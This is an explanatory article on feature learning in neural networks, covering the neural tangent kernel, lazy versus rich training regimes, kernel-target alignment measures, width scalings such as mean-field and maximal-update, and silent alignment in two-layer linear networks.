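# Feature learning and kernel regimes in neural networks: does non-linear training align tangent features with the signal?

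## Kernels, tangent features and the question

Feature learning is the change during training in a neural network's features, the intermediate quantities it computes from its inputs. A network is a function f(x; θ) that maps an input x, such as an image, to an output using a long list θ of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps so that the outputs on a set of labelled examples move closer to the labels. The features usually change too, but under some conditions a network fits its training data while its features stay almost exactly as they were at random initialization. It then behaves like a kernel method, an older and better understood kind of learning algorithm whose features are fixed before training.

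Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this happens to networks of infinite width. Their result gave theorists a model of training that they could solve exactly, but it left out feature learning, which many people credit for the success of deep learning. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, derives the result for physics students and then objects that a network with frozen features "cannot be the crux of deep learning". A common view is that features that are free to move come to align with the structure of the task. Testing this requires defining the features and measuring their direction.

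### Prediction from similarities

A kernel is a function K(x, x') that scores how similar two inputs are. Given n training inputs and their labels, a kernel method predicts the output at a new input from its weighted similarities to the training inputs. Kernel regression does this with the formula

f(x) = k(x)' K⁻¹ y.

Here K is the n-by-n matrix of similarities among the training inputs, k(x) is the vector of similarities between x and each training input, and y is the vector of labels. A prime on a vector or matrix means transpose, while x′ is a second input. If K has an inverse, K⁻¹y is the vector of weights that makes the formula return the right label at every training input.

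Every kernel K has a list of features φ(x) such that K(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x'). Kernel regression is linear regression on those features, with the smallest weights that fit the data. Training uses the labels to set the weights but doesn't change the features, so it can't fix an unsuitable kernel.

### Tangent features and the tangent kernel

A network's output is not linear in its parameters, but over a small enough range any smooth function is nearly linear. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, study what happens when one replaces the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ₀:

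f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This is the linearized network. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) plays the part of the features, and the displacement θ − θ₀ plays the part of the weights. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, call the gradient of the output with respect to all the parameters the tangent features of the input x. There is one entry per parameter, and it measures how far the output at x would move if that parameter moved a little. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of the tangent features of two inputs:

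K(x, x'; θ) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x'; θ).

Two inputs are similar in this sense when the same small change to the parameters moves both outputs together. Lee and colleagues call the kernel of a finite network at a given moment of training the empirical kernel, and "empirical NTK" is now a common name for it.

The gradient of the network's output with respect to the last layer's weights is the vector of hidden-layer activations, so those weights contribute the inner product of two inputs' activations to the NTK. This term is called the hidden-feature kernel, or conjugate kernel. The weights of earlier layers contribute the rest, so a researcher who looks only at hidden activations sees only part of the NTK.

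The NTK earns its place because it governs training. Take the squared loss, ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and let gradient descent proceed in very small steps. The parameters then move according to

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ).

By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x; θ)·dθ/dt. Substituting gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Each training error pushes on the output at x in proportion to the similarity between x and the training input concerned. If f now stands for the vector of outputs at the n training inputs, the equation becomes

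df/dt = −K(f − y),

where f − y is the residual, the gap between predictions and labels. Nothing so far assumes a wide network. The equation holds at every instant for any differentiable network, with the K of that instant. The difficulty is that θ moves, so the tangent features move, and K moves with them.

If K does stay fixed, the equation is linear and has an exact solution. The residual at time t is e^(−Kt)(f₀ − y), where f₀ holds the outputs at initialization, and the prediction at a new input tends to

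f₀(x) + k(x)' K⁻¹ (y − f₀).

That is kernel regression on the difference between the labels and the network's initial output, and it reduces to the formula given earlier when the initial output is zero. Jacot and colleagues showed that the premise holds in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, under a particular normalization of the weights. The NTK at initialization then converges to a limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters, and it stays there throughout training, unaffected by the labels.

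### Which patterns a kernel learns first

A kernel splits functions into independent patterns, its eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ. On the training inputs these are the eigenvectors of the matrix K. If cᵢ is the component of the residual along the i-th of them, the training equation separates into

dcᵢ/dt = −λᵢcᵢ, so that cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) e^(−λᵢt).

Each pattern shrinks at its own rate, and the rate is the eigenvalue.

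The error shrinks much faster for some patterns than for others. Jacot and colleagues computed the top three kernel eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, using a network of width 10,000 to approximate an infinite one. The eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error in the first pattern, which is almost a constant function, halves in about 15 units of training time, while the next two take about 640 and 890. This ordering is called spectral bias. Baratin and colleagues point out that a version of it still holds when the kernel changes during training, because the kernel's current eigenvalues determine how fast each pattern is learned in the next small step.

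How well a kernel suits a task therefore depends on where the labels lie among its eigenvectors. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) used this in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* to explain why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones. They took two classes from MNIST and two from the image collection CIFAR, and projected the true and random labels onto the eigenvectors of an infinite-width kernel. The kernel was that of a two-layer network with only the first layer trained and a ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The true labels lay much more along the top eigenvectors, and training on them converged faster. A wide enough network still fits the random labels eventually, so zero training loss is no evidence that a kernel suits its task.

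In that account the kernel never changes. A kernel can be well aligned with a task from the start because the architecture happens to suit the data, so a network that trains fast on true labels has not necessarily learned any features.

### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) gave the fixed-kernel case its usual name, lazy training, in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Any model stays close to its linearization for the first few steps, but in lazy training it stays close until training stops. This happens when the loss falls a long way while the derivative of the model with respect to its parameters hardly changes. The NTK also hardly changes in the lazy regime, whereas in the rich, or feature-learning, regime both the NTK and the hidden features change substantially. The two regimes are the ends of a range, and where a network falls depends more on choices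 of scale, such as the size of its output, than on its being a neural network.

### Two meanings of non-linearity

The word "non-linear" is ambiguous here because a network's output can be non-linear in its parameters or, through its activation function, in its input. Lee and colleagues contrast deep linear networks, which are linear in their inputs but not in their parameters, with the very wide networks covered by their theorem, which respond linearly to parameter updates but usually not to inputs.

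A linear network of two layers shows how far the two come apart. Let f(x) = a'Wx, with a matrix W, a vector a and no activation function between them. As a function of x this is a straight line or a flat plane, whatever the parameters. But the parameters multiply each other, so the tangent features depend on them: the gradient with respect to a is Wx, and the gradient with respect to W contains a. Working out the inner product gives

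K(x, x') = x·(W'W + |a|² I) x',

where I is the identity matrix. As W changes, the matrix W'W can stretch along one direction of the input space, and the kernel then gives that direction more weight. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, analyse such networks and find that, from a small initialization and with whitened data, the kernel can take its final shape before the loss has appreciably fallen.

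The opposite case is a linearized ReLU network, which can learn a curved boundary between classes even though its kernel stays fixed during training. The "non-linear training" that might align tangent features must therefore mean training a model that is non-linear in its parameters. Alignment does not require a non-linear activation function, although the activation determines which patterns a kernel can represent and may change how alignment comes about.

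### Measuring alignment

Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, proposed the standard measure. For a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1, they argue, the ideal kernel would be the matrix yy', whose entry is +1 for a pair with the same label and −1 for a pair with different labels. The alignment of K with y is the cosine of the angle between K and that ideal:

A = y'Ky / (‖K‖ |y|²).

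The norm ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. In a simple example with two training points, the labels are y = (1, −1), each point has similarity 1 with itself, and the two points have similarity s with each other. The label vector is then an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 1 − s.

| Similarity s between the two points | y'Ky | ‖K‖ | Alignment A | Rate at which the error along y shrinks |
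|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 1.5 |

A kernel that treats the two differently labelled points as similar learns the task a third as fast as one that distinguishes them. More generally, when a network starts from zero output, the squared loss (with its factor of ½) initially falls at the rate y'Ky.

Dividing by ‖K‖ removes the effect of overall size. Multiplying a kernel by ten makes every pattern learn ten times faster, just as a tenfold learning rate would, and leaves both the alignment and the final kernel regression unchanged. Real kernels do grow, so the distinction has practical weight. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, trained a ReLU network with 500 units per hidden layer to tell odd digits from even ones and compared it with a simulation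 in which the kernel stayed at its initial value. The network's loss fell faster. They then scaled the frozen kernel up to the size of the network's final one, and it still lagged. Some of the speed must have come from the kernel's change of shape. (The comparison is about training loss; it leaves test error aside.)

The kernel with s = 0 in the table has a raw alignment of 0.71, even though it is a multiple of the identity matrix and so aligns equally with every labelling. For n points, the identity has an alignment of 1/√n, or 0.1 for a batch of a hundred, so raw values from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

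A second distortion comes from the features' mean. Many kernels have a large part of their strength in the constant function, as the MNIST eigenvalues showed. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, therefore subtract from each feature its mean over the data before computing the alignment. Their example has two tight clusters, one per class, and the kernel x·x' + 1. A straight line separates the classes perfectly, but the uncentred alignment is only 0.707 with equal clusters and changes with the balance between the classes, while the centred alignment is always 1. Across many kernels on a gene-splicing dataset, centred alignment had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy, compared with −0.45 for uncentred alignment. The two versions were much closer on their other four datasets, so centring does not always matter, but there is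 little reason to leave it out.

### Labels and signal

The vector y in these formulas is usually the vector of training labels. These labels combine a signal, which carries over to new data, with noise from mislabelled examples, measurement error and accidents of a small sample. A kernel can therefore align with y by aligning with either the signal or the noise.

Shan and Bordelon have a toy model that makes the danger plain, though they built it for another purpose. They dropped the network and let a kernel's features follow whatever change would most reduce the loss at the next step, at a speed γ. Starting from zero output, the kernel ends at

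K₀ + γyy',

the initial kernel plus a multiple of the ideal one. Alignment comes out of nothing more than pressure to train faster. But the y in this formula is the vector of training labels, and if half of them are random, the kernel aligns with the random half just as readily.

Raising a kernel's alignment with the available labels can lower its alignment with held-out labels. Cristianini and colleagues showed this on a breast cancer dataset by reweighting a kernel's eigenvectors to better match the labels they had. With 80 per cent of the data labelled, alignment rose from 0.076 to 0.228 on the labelled part and from 0.092 to 0.219 on the held-out part. With 20 per cent labelled, alignment on the labelled part rose more, from 0.072 to 0.273, but alignment on the held-out part fell from 0.081 to 0.034. Measuring alignment with the signal therefore requires fresh inputs with clean labels,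 which Baratin and colleagues used in their runs with label noise.

The same caution applies to theory. Arora and colleagues bound the test loss of a very wide two-layer network by roughly √(2y'K⁻¹y/n), which is small when the labels lie along eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues. The theorem does not cover the final kernel of a trained network, because it requires a kernel fixed without reference to the labels. The toy model shows why that condition is needed. With K = K₀ + γyy', the quantity y'K⁻¹y can never exceed 1/γ, so the formula can give a small value even when the labels are pure noise.

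### The three claims

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) summarizes the current view of the rich regime: representations adapt during training, the effective kernel evolves toward the target function, and this can greatly reduce the data needed for learning when the initial kernel is poorly suited to the task. This may well be right, but the three claims need different evidence.

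1. **The kernel moves.** One compares the NTK before and after training. Growth in size alone should not count for much. Jacot and colleagues saw the kernel of a network of width 500 inflate within 200 steps, and as far as inflation goes, the network has only raised its own learning rate.

2. **The kernel moves toward the signal.** Here the alignment has to rise, and it has to rise with labels that training did not use or with a target function that the experimenter knows. A rise on the training labels is compatible with memorized noise.

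3. **The move improves generalization.** This is a claim about errors on new data, and it needs a comparison with a network, or a kernel machine, whose kernel did not make the same move.

Alignment with the signal makes the third claim plausible but does not establish it. Cristianini and colleagues argued that a highly aligned kernel guarantees a simple classifier with low error. Cortes and colleagues later found an error in the proof and proved a version for centred alignment. Their result guarantees that a good predictor exists, but gradient descent might settle on a different one. The initial kernel might also have been good enough for the amount of data, in which case a better one would change little except the training time.

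## What decides whether the kernel moves

Whether the kernel moves is the easiest of the three claims to settle, because much of the answer follows from quantities one can compute before training starts. Chizat and colleagues derived a single ratio by comparing how much a step of gradient descent reduces the loss with how much it changes the tangent features.

Let f be the vector of outputs on the training inputs, Df its derivative with respect to the parameters (whose rows are the tangent features), and D²f its second derivative. The loss is L = ½|f − y|². A step of size η moves the parameters a distance η|∇L|. The loss then falls by a fraction of about

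η|∇L|² / L,

while the derivative changes by a fraction of at most

η|∇L| ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖.

Training is lazy when the first fraction is much larger than the second. At initialization the size of the gradient ∇L is roughly ‖Df‖ |f₀ − y|. Substituting this and ignoring a factor of two gives the condition

κ = |f₀ − y| ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1.

Here |f₀ − y| is the distance from the network's initial outputs to the targets. ‖Df‖ measures how far the outputs can move per unit of movement in the parameters, and its square is the largest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix. ‖D²f‖ measures how fast the tangent features change as the parameters move. To fit the data, the parameters have to move about |f₀ − y| / ‖Df‖. Multiplying this by ‖D²f‖ gives the resulting change in Df, and dividing that change by ‖Df‖ gives κ, a rough estimate of the relative change in the tangent features by the time the network fits its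 data.

The forecast based on κ is too low when the residual lies along patterns with small eigenvalues, because the parameters then have to move further. It can also be too high, because training may be lazy even when κ is large, as Chizat and colleagues note.

### Output scale

Multiplying the network's output by α multiplies both Df and D²f by α. The numerator of κ then gains one factor of α and the denominator gains two, so κ falls as 1/α. If the output is a hundred times larger, the tangent features need to change only a hundredth as much.

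This works only if the initial output is at or near zero. Otherwise |αf₀ − y| grows with α, and κ levels off. Pairing every hidden unit with another that has the same input weights and the opposite output weight makes the initial output zero, as does subtracting the initial output from the network's output. Under this condition, large initial weights have the same effect as a large α. Doubling all the weights of a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by eight.

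Chizat and colleagues also proved theorems to this effect. They assume the model's output is zero at initialization, and they divide the loss by α² so that training runs at a comparable speed for every α. They then compare the model with its linearization. Over any fixed training time, the parameters move a distance of order 1/α, and the outputs of the two models stay within order 1/α of each other. For the squared loss, the output bound holds however long training lasts if small parameter changes around initialization can move the training outputs in any direction.

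The proofs require the model's derivative to vary smoothly but assume nothing specific to neural networks, so almost any parametric model can be made lazy by scaling up its output. This may be undesirable, since the image networks that Chizat and colleagues trained became less accurate as α rose. A large α keeps the tangent features nearly fixed, but the theorems do not guarantee that a small α will change them in a useful way.

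### Width and the prefactor

Jacot and colleagues obtained their frozen kernel by making the network wide, and it is tempting to conclude that width is what makes training lazy. The same ratio shows why this is only half right. Take a two-layer network with m hidden units and output

f = α(m) Σᵢ φ(θᵢ),

where θᵢ holds the parameters of the i-th unit and φ(θᵢ) is that unit's contribution. The prefactor α(m) is an output scale that may depend on the width.

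At initialization the contributions are random with mean zero, so they partly cancel, and their sum has size α(m)√m. The squared derivative ‖Df‖² adds up over all the units and has size m α(m)². The second derivative does not add up in this way. A unit's parameters affect only that unit's contribution, so ‖D²f‖ is no larger than the curvature of the most curved single unit, which has size α(m). With labels of ordinary size, the ratio is then at most of order

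m^(−1/2) + 1/(m α(m)).

With 10,000 units and the NTK prefactor 1/√m, both terms are 0.01 and the bound is about 0.02. With the prefactor 1/m, the first term is still 0.01 but the second is 1, so the bound is about 1. Increasing the width to a million units would lower the bound to 0.002 with the NTK prefactor but leave it at about 1 with the prefactor 1/m. These figures leave out constants, and an upper bound of 1 doesn't prove that a network is rich. Adding units forces laziness only if m α(m) grows with m.

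The prefactor 1/m leads to the mean-field limit, in which the network is described by the distribution of its units' parameters instead of by individual units. This distribution keeps changing during training even when the number of units is infinite.

### Two kinds of infinite width

The mean-field limit originally applied to networks with one hidden layer. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) extended the comparison to any depth by classifying the ways to scale a network with its width m. In this scheme, each layer's weights have a multiplier and an initial size, and these and the learning rate are all powers of m. Yang and Hu exclude scalings that make activations or outputs blow up, as well as those under which the output never changes. Under the remaining scalings, training changes each activation in the last hidden layer by an amount of order m^(−r).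 They proved that each of these scalings falls into exactly one of two classes. If r = 0, the features move even at infinite width, and if r > 0, the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

In a wide two-layer network with the NTK scaling, the output can change even though each hidden unit barely does. Each unit reaches the output through a weight of size 1/√m. The unit's gradient is proportional to this weight, so its activation moves by about 1/√m, which vanishes as the width m grows. These movements are coordinated, so when the output sums all m of them, each multiplied by its weight, the total change is about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. In the mean-field scaling, the output weights are of size 1/m and the hidden weights take steps larger by a factor of m to compensate, so each activation moves by an amount that does not shrink with width.

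| Scaling | Learning rate, as width m grows | Change in each hidden activation | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/m | m^(−1/2) | Fixed kernel |
| NTK | constant | m^(−1/2) | Fixed kernel |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | m | constant | Features move |
| Maximal-update | constant | constant | Features move |

The standard scaling is the default in common software. Yang and Hu show that its learning rate has to shrink as 1/m to keep the output from blowing up after a single step, but the features then stop moving in the limit. To fix this, they proposed the maximal-update parametrization, which divides the output by a further √m, keeps the learning rate constant and rescales the first layer so that it learns too. It is the only scaling in which every layer's update has the largest effect possible without a blow-up. With one hidden layer, it coincides with the mean-field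 scaling. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter.

The theorem covers a fixed number of training steps as the width grows, and its proof assumes a tanh activation or a smoothed version of ReLU. It does not imply that finite-width networks are lazy under the standard scaling. For them, r describes a trend as width increases.

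Yang and Hu also define feature learning by the hidden activations, which can change while the NTK stays fixed. For example, training only W in the two-layer linear network a'Wx from the previous section changes the activations Wx but not the tangent features. Yang and Hu note this exception to their theorem and exclude linear activations because of it.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say it is "now widely accepted that infinite-width neural networks can learn features". They attribute the difference between the lazy and rich regimes to how fast the final layer's weights shrink as the width m grows. If the weights shrink as m^(−1/2), the network is in the lazy regime, because tiny changes throughout it are enough to change the output. If they shrink as 1/m, the rest of the network has to change more to compensate, which gives the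 rich regime. They compare the lazy regime to a material that deforms elastically, keeping its internal structure intact, and the rich regime to one that deforms plastically.

The same choice exists at finite width. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three, on two-dimensional inputs. With α = 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With α = 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved.

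In that picture, features move and also find the right directions, but the general definition of feature learning is weaker. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what the term means. They regard only one requirement as common ground, that a given input's hidden activations must change from their initial values. This is a version of the first claim, and a network could satisfy it by moving its features in a useless direction.

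### A dispute over frozen features

A few years earlier, users of the forum LessWrong debated at length what a fixed kernel rules out. The post that started the debate, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, argues that networks in the NTK limit can neither learn features nor transfer what they have learned to a new task. (GP stands for Gaussian process, and refers here to a related limit in which features are also fixed.) If hidden units never change, a car detector, for example, must already exist at random initialization, which is extremely unlikely for any complicated function. Training on one task can affect a second only by changing the starting point for the same regression.

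The commenter johnswentworth asked why the hidden units should stay fixed when the output does not, and the post's author answered with the scaling argument for the 1/√m changes. The commenter came to accept the mathematics but not the interpretation, arguing that useful features might be combinations of many activations, in which small changes can add up. This is a fair point, since the output is itself such a combination. The author agreed that some combinations change substantially but expected that almost all do not.

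Yang and Hu show that in the NTK limit, the hidden-feature kernel (divided by the width) does not change, so the combinations that account for most of the variation in the activations do not change either. They also trained networks on Word2Vec, a task in which a model learns a vector for each word, and plotted the vectors for American cities and states along their main directions of variation. Cities and states separated in the feature-learning limit, but the NTK's vectors were essentially random.

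The commenter also objected that the starting point can matter a great deal. When a model has more parameters than data, many solutions fit, and the starting point influences which of them training reaches. The author conceded this and weakened the claim, saying instead that the NTK does "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible". On this view, for earlier training to help, eyes have to correlate with the output in the same way in both tasks, not just be relevant to both. If the sign of the second target is flipped, the earlier training does harm.

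Here too Yang and Hu have a sharper result. If one discards the old output layer and attaches a new one, as people often do, then pretraining in the NTK limit is no better than random initialization, even when one goes on to train the whole network. If one keeps the output layer, their argument no longer rules out a benefit. The objection about starting points therefore survives, but only in the second case. (What large pretrained models do in practice is a separate question, because they are not at infinite width.)

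Other replies relied on evidence about real networks. One commenter cited research on "lottery tickets", which found that a large random network can contain a smaller network that performs as well as a trained one, so the car detector may exist at initialization after all. The author replied that searching for the right subnetwork is itself a kind of training, and that a few good detectors among a vast number of random units would barely affect the kernel. This seems right, because a fixed kernel combines all its features without using the labels.

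The commenter johnswentworth also thought it implausible that a model without features could match ordinary networks on the original task but fail at transfer. The author responded by citing a comparison in which kernel solutions computed from finite networks fell further behind ordinary training on harder tasks, by 0.5 per cent on MNIST, 13 per cent on CIFAR and 18 per cent on a subset of the photo collection ImageNet. These accuracy gaps support the view that something beyond the initial kernel matters, but they don't by themselves show what the trained networks' features had aligned with.

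Someone also asked whether feature learning should fade as networks get larger. The author replied that people usually increase depth along with width, and that a network approaches the NTK limit only if the ratio of depth to width goes to zero. Yang and Hu's classification gives another answer, that whether it fades depends on how one changes the scaling as the width grows. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a forum post from April 2026, takes a similar view, rejecting the NTK limit as an account of how networks learn in favor of mean-field theory.

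### How the kernel moves

Scaling arguments give the size of the kernel's movement but not its direction. For that one needs an equation for the kernel itself. Applying the chain rule to K(x, x'), as one does to the output, gives

dK(x, x')/dt = −Σᵢ K₃(x, x', xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where K₃(x, x', xᵢ) = ∇K(x, x')·∇f(xᵢ). K₃ takes three inputs instead of two, and it records how a push on the output at xᵢ alters the similarity between x and x'. Since K is a product of first derivatives of the output, K₃ contains second derivatives. If the model is linear in its parameters, these are zero and the kernel cannot move. This is the same curvature that appears as ‖D²f‖ in the laziness ratio.

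K₃ changes too, at a rate that involves a four-input function K₄, and so on without end. Huang and Yau (2019) derived this chain of equations for deep fully connected networks in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*. With the NTK scaling, smooth activations and some conditions on the data, they proved that the kernel changes at a rate of order 1/m, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that grows with training time. Earlier proofs had given only 1/√m, although experiments suggested 1/m. Huang and Yau also showed that a truncated chain can approximate the kernel's path for a limited time, and that keeping more levels reduces the error.

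The kernel therefore moves only if the model is non-linear in its parameters and the residual is nonzero. It stops moving once the network fits every label exactly. Noise in the labels moves it as much as signal does.

Nothing in the equation makes the kernel move toward the labels, as a network with two parameters shows. Its output on a single training input is f = ab − 1, and training starts from a = b = 1, where the output is zero and the kernel, a² + b², is 2. Fitting a label of ½ raises ab to 1.5 and the kernel to 3. Fitting a label of −½ lowers ab to 0.5 and the kernel to 1, so the output becomes less sensitive to changes in the parameters.

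With only one training point the kernel can change in strength but not in shape. A similar argument covers alignment, however. For any network that starts from zero output, the initial rate of change of y'Ky is

Σᵢⱼₖ K₃(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) yᵢ yⱼ yₖ.

This expression contains three factors of y, so replacing y with −y changes its sign. The initial rate of change of ‖K‖ also changes sign, but the alignment A is the same for y and −y. So if alignment rises at the start of training on one set of labels, it falls at the same rate when training starts from the same parameters with the classes +1 and −1 swapped, even though the swap doesn't make the task less suited to the network.

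A general tendency to align must then come from slightly later in training, when K₄ adds a term with an even number of label factors. Huang and Yau estimate that K₃ and K₄ are of the same order, 1/m, at initialization, so this term can soon matter, but the hierarchy does not determine its sign either. Theories that build on the hierarchy must assume or derive the sign. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume it is positive in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. Deriving it requires specifying the network, its initialization and the data.

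## Linear networks, where the alignment can be calculated

The hierarchy of kernel equations does not determine the sign of the alignment, but Atanasov and colleagues derived it by hand for the two-layer linear network f(x) = a'Wx. They assumed small initial weights, a linear target, and whitened inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction. The target is y = sβ·x, where the unit vector β is the only input direction that affects the target and s is the strength of the signal. The initial weights have scale σ, so |a|² starts near σ².

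### How the target direction enters the kernel

With the squared loss averaged over the training set, gradient descent in very small steps gives

da/dt = W(sβ − W'a) and dW/dt = a(sβ − W'a)'.

The network computes (W'a)·x, so sβ − W'a is the part of the target it has yet to learn. At the start W'a has a size of about σ², which is negligible next to s. Dropping it leaves

da/dt = sWβ and dW/dt = s aβ'.

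According to the second equation, W changes only in its response to β. Its response to every other input direction stays at its small initial value. Let b = Wβ be the hidden layer's response to a unit input along β. Then da/dt = sb and db/dt = sa, so a + b grows as e^(st) while a − b shrinks as e^(−st). After a few multiples of 1/s the two vectors are nearly equal, and W ≈ aβ'. The NTK of this network is x·(W'W + |a|²I)x', which becomes

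K(x, x') ≈ |a|² x·(ββ' + I)x'.

The kernel has gained a spike along β and is now twice as strong in that direction as in any other.

Flipping the labels changes the sign of s. Then a − b grows instead, W tends to −aβ', and W'W is the same as before. The kernel aligns with either labelling, although the initial rate of alignment has opposite signs for the two. The kernel's strength along β is |a|² + |b|², and solving the early equations gives

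(|a₀|² + |b₀|²) cosh(2st) + 2(a₀·b₀) sinh(2st).

The sinh term changes sign with the labels and can start out negative. The cosh term is even in the labels, always grows, and eventually outweighs the sinh term unless a₀ and b₀ exactly cancel. In this network, the later, even term is therefore positive, as theories built on the hierarchy often have to assume.

The direction β comes from the training labels. Early in training, the force on W is the average of yᵢxᵢ, the training inputs weighted by their labels. With fewer examples than input dimensions, this average depends only on the part of the true target that lies in the span of the training inputs, and label noise changes its direction further. The kernel aligns with the resulting direction, even if it differs from that of the true target.

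### Two timescales

The approximation fails once W'a is no longer small, but by then the weights have an orderly form. The matrix aa' − WW' never changes during training, and it starts at a size of about σ², so W has to stay close to aβ'. Only the length of a is left to change. Its square, u² = |a|², follows

du²/dt = 2u²(s − u²),

an S-shaped curve that rises from about σ² to s. The network's output is u²β·x and its kernel is u² x·(ββ' + I)x', so in this phase the kernel grows without changing shape.

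Alignment takes about 1/s, whatever the size of the initial weights. The loss falls at a time of order (1/s) log(s/σ²), when u² becomes comparable to s. Solving the equation for u² puts the halfway point at half of that expression. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment, because the kernel aligns before the loss starts to fall. The gap between the two times widens slowly as σ shrinks. Making the initial weights a hundred times smaller delays the fall in the loss by only 4.6/s.

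### An example with two inputs

Suppose a network with two whitened inputs and one hidden unit, f = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), has to learn the target x₁. Then s = 1 and β = (1, 0). The kernel's strength is w₁² + a² along x₁ and w₂² + a² along x₂. If training starts from a = w₁ = w₂ = 0.01, half the total strength initially lies along x₁.

| Time | Share of the kernel along x₁ | Total strength of the kernel | Loss, as a share of its initial value |
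|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0004 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.0023 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.016 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 59% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 0.3% |

Early on, a and w₁ both grow as 0.01e^t while w₂ stays at 0.01. At time 2, a and w₁ are about 0.074. The share is then 0.663, close to its limit of 2/3, and the loss has fallen by 1.1 per cent. The kernel hardly turns any further during the rest of training, when nearly all the learning happens.

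Now let all three parameters start at 10, with the initial output subtracted so that the network again starts from zero. To fit the target, aw₁ has to rise from 100 to 101 while aw₂ returns to 100. The quantity a² − w₁² − w₂² stays at −100 throughout training, which fixes the end point at a² = 100.67, w₁² = 101.33 and w₂² = 99.34. The share of the kernel along x₁ has moved from 0.5 to 0.5025. Both networks end up computing exactly or almost exactly x₁, and both have the same architecture and no activation function. (The laziness ratio κ is about 3,000 for the small start and 0.003 for the large one.)

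### Regression with the final kernel

If the kernel settles on its shape while it is still tiny, the trained network is a kernel machine, though with a kernel that depends on the data. Atanasov and colleagues proved this for any model whose kernel follows such a schedule. Let the kernel have a small size ε until time τ, and let it afterwards equal g(t)K∞, a fixed kernel multiplied by a growing number. Before τ the residual can change only by a fraction of order ετ. After τ the factor g(t) acts like a varying learning rate, which affects the speed of kernel regression but not its result. The network therefore ends at

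f(x) = k∞(x)' K∞⁻¹ y,

up to errors that vanish with the size of the initial weights.

The theorem assumes the schedule but not linearity. The calculation above shows that linear networks follow this schedule, but for other networks it has to be checked by experiment. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. The alignment levelled off around time 50, while the loss and the size of the kernel only began to change around time 300. On test digits, regression with the final NTK closely reproduced the network's predictions, but regression with the initial NTK did not.

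The result was similar for two classes of whitened CIFAR images. The researchers report the same effect with tanh activations. They also used the Adam optimizer to train a wide residual network, a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, on 100 whitened CIFAR images. Its kernel finished aligning before it started to grow, and the final kernel's predictions correlated strongly with the network's. These tests show that the two-phase schedule does not depend on linearity, at least for small initial weights and whitened images.

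### Inputs that are not whitened

The spike forms along β because the inputs are whitened. If the inputs instead have covariance matrix Σ, the early equation for the first layer becomes dW/dt = s aβ'Σ, and the spike forms along Σβ. For example, suppose two inputs have variances 9 and 1, and the target weights them equally. The spike first points along (9, 1), which is 39 degrees away from the target direction (1, 1). W has to turn back toward β to fit the target, and it does so while the loss is falling.

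A two-layer linear network still ends with a kernel proportional to x·(ββ' + I)x', so the final kernel is still aligned, but the alignment is no longer complete before the loss starts to fall. ReLU networks also agree less closely with kernel regression. Atanasov and colleagues whitened 1,000 CIFAR images to different degrees. The less they whitened the images, the longer the alignment kept changing as the loss fell, and the worse the final NTK predicted the network's outputs. Even on unwhitened images, the final NTK predicted the outputs much better than the initial kernel did.

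Natural data vary much more in some directions than in others. Their variances often fall off as a power law, so that the k-th most variable direction has a variance of about k^(−p). *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) solves a very wide two-layer linear network with such inputs and a target whose squared strengths fall off as k^(−q). In the solution, each eigenvalue of the hidden-feature kernel is the sum of a part inherited from the inputs and a part that training adds.

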